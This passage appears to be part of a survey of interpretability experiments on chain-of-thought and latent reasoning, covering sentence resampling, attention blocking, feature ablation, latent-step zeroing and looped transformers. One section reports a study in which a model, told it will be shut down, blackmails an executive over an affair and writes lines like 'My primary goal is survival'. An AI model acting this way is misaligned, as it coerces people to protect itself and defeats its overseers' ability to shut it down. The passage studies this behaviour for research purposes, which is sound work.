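where $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the answer with a different one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 if the two distributions are equal. If 80 percent of continuations give the right answer with the sentence and 40 percent without it, and all others give the same wrong answer, the divergence is 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

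By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five base-16 digits at four binary digits each would give 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. The model began with 20, and its chance of ending with the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. That chance rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forced answers did not reveal the importance of this sentence.

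The same samples show how one sentence affects another. In a problem about printed page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. The remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a step-by-step check by 0.32.

This method measures the effect of having written one kind of sentence instead of another. It is poorly suited to testing a number as a variable, because "12 × 4 = 48" and "12 × 4 = 54" probably have such similar vectors that the filter would treat them as the same sentence. The estimates are also noisy for sentences that the model nearly always writes, because few of the 100 samples differ. Bogdan and colleagues warn of high variance when fewer than about ten differ.

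They also kept the text fixed and blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer, then measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. Because the text was fixed, the effect could travel only through the stored keys and values. The results correlated weakly with the sentence-to-sentence effects from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. A close match would be surprising, because resampling also lets the effect travel through changed text. In the binary problem, blocking attention revealed links from the decision to recheck "20 bits" to the later sentence noting the conflict with 19, and to the explanation that leading zeros don't count. The team acknowledges that blocking attention to one of a model's own sentences creates a situation that did not occur in training.

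### Sentences that the model would not write

Text edits face a similar objection. A handwritten sentence may not fit the model's train of thought, so if the model ignores it, that may be weak evidence about the effect of the model's own sentences. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compares handwritten sentences with the model's own, using a fictional scenario in which a model with access to company emails learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail.

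The team inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or a change of approach. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different run. These barely changed the rate of blackmail. The team also had the model continue from the chosen point many times and picked a sentence with the intended meaning from the continuations. These resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

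Inserted sentences also differed in how often they had no visible effect on the text that followed:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In mathematics the ranking was reversed, and resampled sentences were the most likely to have no effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections to a calculation depend less on context than changes to a strategy do. The objection is therefore serious for decisions but weaker for edits to arithmetic like those of Zhu and colleagues.

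The comparison may also exaggerate how much it matters who wrote the sentence. One handwritten insertion reads "Actually, I'm not sure about this". A resampled one reads "However, that's speculative", right after the model has speculated about who might have the executive's passcode. The second is more probable in its context, but it also criticizes the preceding idea more directly. Matching the sentences for content would separate the effect of their source from the effect of what they say.

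Resampling is difficult because models repeat themselves. If an experimenter removes "12 × 4 = 48", the model may write it again one sentence later, because the question still contains both factors. Macar and colleagues kept resampling wherever the content reappeared and counted the attempts needed to remove it. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Plans were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more.

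The result for plans is less informative than it looks because the filter partly selects for the outcome. Runs in which a plan to threaten the executive never reappears are mostly runs in which the model decided on something else. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain by this selection. But that score applies only to the written sentences, and Macar and colleagues note that a model's internal states may differ from what it writes.

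#### Moving reasoning between prompts

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to an interchange intervention. The source prompt is a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B. The base prompt is the same question without the hint. The team took a chain of thought written with the hint, copied its first sentences into the base run and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this for 40 questions, cutting off the copied text after each sentence in turn.

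The more sentences Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. None of the copied texts mentioned the hint. The researchers conclude that the hint slightly influences many small choices as the model reasons. They also found that the model wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when it had seen a hint.

However, they had selected texts that ended in the hinted answer. With or without a hint, any text chosen for its ending will, on average, make that ending more likely as more of the text appears. A useful control would be to copy texts that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If those produced the same curve, we could learn little about hints in particular from the gradual rise, though the fall in "Wait" would still need explaining.

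### Concepts shared with a direct answer

None of the text experiments shows whether a model uses the same internal representations when it reasons as when it answers directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, using five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They ran each question with and without a chain of thought and kept the cases in which both runs gave the same answer. They then decomposed the residual stream at the answer position into features, using the same sparse autoencoder for both runs so that a given feature means the same thing in each.

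They next took the direct run, removed every feature that was also active in the run with reasoning, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Removing these shared features had a large effect, usually greatest in the middle-to-late layers, and removing them from the run with reasoning had a similarly large effect. Removing the same number of features active in only one run had almost no effect, even when the size of the change was matched.

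The amount of overlap predicted this effect poorly. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median drop in probability 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. So even when two runs activate similar features, those features may not matter for the answer.

Removing features shows that the answer depends on them, but not that they represent the reasoning. Both runs are about to produce an answer in the same format, so some shared features may only mean "now name an option". Removing these would lower the probability of any answer. Removing the strongest features of the direct run, whether or not they were shared, lowered the probability slightly more than removing the shared features did, which is consistent with this explanation.

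An experimenter could test whether the shared features carry the answer or the format by replacing their values with those from a source question that has a different answer. Features that carry the answer should then produce the source's answer, while features for the format should change nothing. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which Chen and colleagues patched features from a run with reasoning into a run without it. This tests whether reasoning features can influence a direct answer, while removing them tests whether the direct answer depends on them.

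### Zeroing one latent step at a time

Some models reason through a latent chain of thought, passing intermediate vectors from one step to the next instead of writing the steps down. The Coconut method uses the last layer's vector at the current position as the input at the next position, where an ordinary model would use a token. The CODI method also passes vectors on, but it trains the model's hidden states at certain points to match those of a version that writes its reasoning out.

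In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to three language models of up to 4 billion parameters, each with six latent steps. They replaced the vector at one step with zeros, recomputed all later steps and checked whether the final answer changed.

On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, 10 to 20 percent of answers, or more, changed in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the share was mostly below 10 percent. The effect varied between steps and was often largest at the middle steps. Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models built on the same language model, and stronger language models were less sensitive.

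Li and colleagues edited only one latent step at a time, and another step may hold a second copy of the same value, so these low rates don't mean that the latent steps are mostly unnecessary. Zeroing a Coconut vector also leaves the question and all earlier latent steps in the key-value cache, so the vector is not a separating set.

If zeroing a latent vector changes the answer, the computation was sensitive to that vector, but the change does not show what the vector contained. It might have held a subtotal, the remaining operations, the final answer or just a signal that the model is in latent mode. Zeroing removes all of these at once, and the model never receives a zero vector in normal use.

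Li and colleagues addressed the last problem by comparing zeroing with five other replacements in one CODI model: the average vector over all steps, the average for that step, either average with random noise added, and the original vector with random noise added. The pattern across steps was much the same, so it does not depend on using zeros. But all six replacements remove or blur information, and none inserts a value with a known meaning.

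#### When the answer becomes readable

The team also stopped the latent reasoning after each step and had the model answer immediately. On CommonsenseQA, the share of questions solved rose within the first few steps and then levelled off. On GSM8K, it often kept rising until the sixth step.

The score is cumulative, so a question counts as solved once the model answers it correctly at any step, even if a later answer is wrong. On a test with five options per question, a model that guessed independently at each step would appear to solve 20 percent of questions after one step and 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 percent, after six. Real guesses at neighbouring steps are surely correlated, but luck could still explain some of the rise on CommonsenseQA. It is much less of a concern on GSM8K, where the answers are open-ended numbers.

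Li and colleagues also tested whether a latent step can keep two answers open. They used yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently from sample to sample, estimated the probability of each answer at every step, and took the smaller probability as a measure of competition. The model's own output favoured one answer early, but a separate classifier that read the latent vectors gave both answers substantial probability until the last step.

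They interpret this as early commitment in the output and late commitment in the representation. But a classifier that can't detect any information about the answer also gives each option a probability of about 0.5, which yields the highest possible score. The earlier vectors may therefore hold both answers, or neither in a form the classifier can decode. A better test would be to swap a vector from a run that ended in "yes" into a run that ended in "no".

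### Chains and skip connections

To see how the steps affect one another, Li and colleagues combined the two interventions. They zeroed step $t$, stopped at a later step $s$ and measured the change in the model's predictions for the correct answer:

$$W_{t,s} = \text{average of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p^{(s)}_{\text{base}}\;\|\;p^{(s)}_{t\leftarrow 0}\,\big].$$

Six steps give 15 such pairs, 5 of them neighbours, so neighbouring steps would carry 33 percent of the total influence if all pairs had equal influence. For comparison, the team trained the same language models to write out their reasoning and divided each text into at most six steps. In these models, at least 60 percent of the influence ran between neighbouring steps, so the written steps look close to a chain. In the latent models, much more of the influence ran between distant steps and ended at the last ones. Coconut's strongest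 links often ran from early steps straight to the sixth.

Li and colleagues describe these links as skip connections. The network has such routes, because later steps can attend to the cached keys and values of any earlier step. But $W_{t,s}$ measures the total effect of step $t$, including effects that pass through the steps in between.

A strict chain can therefore produce the same pattern. Suppose each latent step passes its result only to the next, and the answer becomes readable at step 6. Stopping at steps 2 to 5 gives an uninformed guess whether or not step 1 is zeroed, so $W_{1,2}$ to $W_{1,5}$ are close to 0. At step 6, zeroing step 1 changes the answer, so $W_{1,6}$ is large. The graph then shows an arrow from step 1 to step 6, although all the information passed through the steps between them. To find a skip connection, the experimenter would zero step 1 while holding steps 2 to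 5 at their unedited values, including their cached keys and values. Any remaining effect at step 6 must have bypassed those steps.

The comparison with written reasoning has another weakness. The team defined a step in both kinds of model by a vector from the last layer. In Coconut, that vector is the entire input to the next position. In an ordinary transformer, editing it can affect later steps only by changing the next token. Even if the two models were organised in the same way, the same edit could reach much further in Coconut.

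### Swapping a latent step between two problems

To find out what a latent step contains, an experimenter can copy it from another problem. Take the pen problem as the base. In the source, Anna buys 3 boxes of 18 pens, gives away 6 and shares the rest between 2 friends, so the source's answer is (54 − 6) ÷ 2 = 24. If the first latent step holds the number of pens bought, copying it into the base run should give (54 − 9) ÷ 3 = 15:

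| Answer after the swap | What the result suggests |
| --- | --- |
| 13 | The model does not use this vector, or it restores the old value from the question |
| 15 | The vector carries the number of pens bought |
| 24 | The vector carries the source's answer, or most of the source problem |
| Something else | The vector matters, but this high-level model does not describe it |

Zeroing the vector might change the answer in any of the last three cases. The two problems need different endings. If both had ended with giving away 9 pens and sharing the rest among 3 friends, a copied subtotal and a copied answer would both have produced 15.

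A second source problem, with 3 boxes of 16 pens, provides a control. Its subtotal is 48, as in the base, so swapping the step should leave the answer at 13 even if the rest of the source problem differs. If the answer changes, the vector carries more than the subtotal, and the experimenter could use DAS to look for a smaller set of directions that carries only the subtotal. Swaps at each of the six steps would show when the subtotal appears. The models may solve some problems in a different order, so a failed swap at step 1 would not rule out the algorithm.

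Latent reasoning steps are easier to edit when their encoding is known in advance. In a version of their multiplication model, Zhu and colleagues replaced several written digits with one latent token. Its vector has ten entries for each digit of the number it stands for, with a 1 marking the right digit and zeros elsewhere. To change 48 to 54, an experimenter would only need to move two of the 1s. Trained to predict these vectors, the model multiplied almost as accurately as with full text, though accuracy on one size of grid problem fell by 9 percent. However, Zhu and colleagues intervened only on written numbers. Editing the latent tokens in the same way would test whether the model still uses numbers as variables when it doesn't write them out.

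One latent token can replace only a limited amount of work. When Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring entries of the grid table, the model had to do up to three times as much work between tokens. It could still predict numbers with one or two digits, but almost never got larger ones right. If a swap fails in such a model, the vector may never have contained the correct value, so the experimenter should first check that the model solves both problems.

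### Looped transformers

A looped transformer also computes in several steps without writing anything, but it does so at a single token position. It applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If $z_t^{(r)}$ is the vector at token $t$ after loop $r$, a simple version of the update is

$$z_t^{(r+1)} = f\big(z_1^{(r)}, \dots, z_t^{(r)}\big),$$

where $f$ has the same weights in every loop. Some versions also feed the original input back in each time.

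Each variable in the unrolled graph therefore needs two indices, $t$ for the token and $r$ for the loop. When $t$ increases, the model receives a new input, which may be a token it has just generated, while increasing $r$ makes it process the same inputs again without generating a token. After the last loop, the model generates a token, and $r$ returns to the first loop at the next position.

| | Written step | Coconut step | Loop |
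| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the step passes on | A token | One vector | The vectors at all positions |
| Does it add a position? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can sampling affect it? | Yes | No | No |

An experimenter has to specify both the position and the loop. Suppose a looped transformer reads the digits 3, 4, 2 and 5 and adds them in pairs. In the first loop, the second position computes 3 + 4 = 7 and the fourth computes 2 + 5 = 7. In the second loop, the fourth position adds the two results and gets 14. Replacing the 7 at the second position with 8 after the first loop changes the sum to 15. Making the same replacement after the second loop leaves it at 14, because the fourth position has already read the old value. An experimenter who knew only that the second position holds the sum of the first two digits could choose the wrong loop and conclude that the value has no effect.

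The loop index also changes what a complete swap has to include. While the model processes a prompt, the next loop depends only on the vectors at all positions, plus the original input if the model feeds it back. Replacing only the vector at the last position leaves the base values at the other positions, and the model can compute the old result again from them. If the model feeds the input back in every loop, the effect of even a swap at all positions may fade, since each loop can return the computation towards the base problem. During text generation, the model may also use keys and values stored in earlier loops, which a swap between two loops does not change.

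All loops share their weights, but like the steps of a recurrent network, they may still encode the same value differently. An experimenter could test this by copying a value from loop 2 of the source run into loop 3 of the base run. A failure would be especially hard to interpret, because fewer loops remain after loop 3 than after loop 2, and the model may need more of them to use the new value.

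The same issue affects the Jacobian lens. Wang and Reid applied the lens to these models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, which also provided the transformer comparison for their edits to Mamba. The effect of a small change on the output depends on how many loops remain, so a direction that favours the word "Newton" after loop 2 may not do so after loop 4, even though the weights are the same. Using a separate lens for each loop can account for this. But as in Mamba, a successful edit along a lens direction is only weak evidence that the network stores the variable there. A causal-abstraction test would instead insert the value from a source problem at a stated token and loop, then check whether the output matches a predicted answer that differs from both the source's and the base's, as with the 15 in the pen problem.
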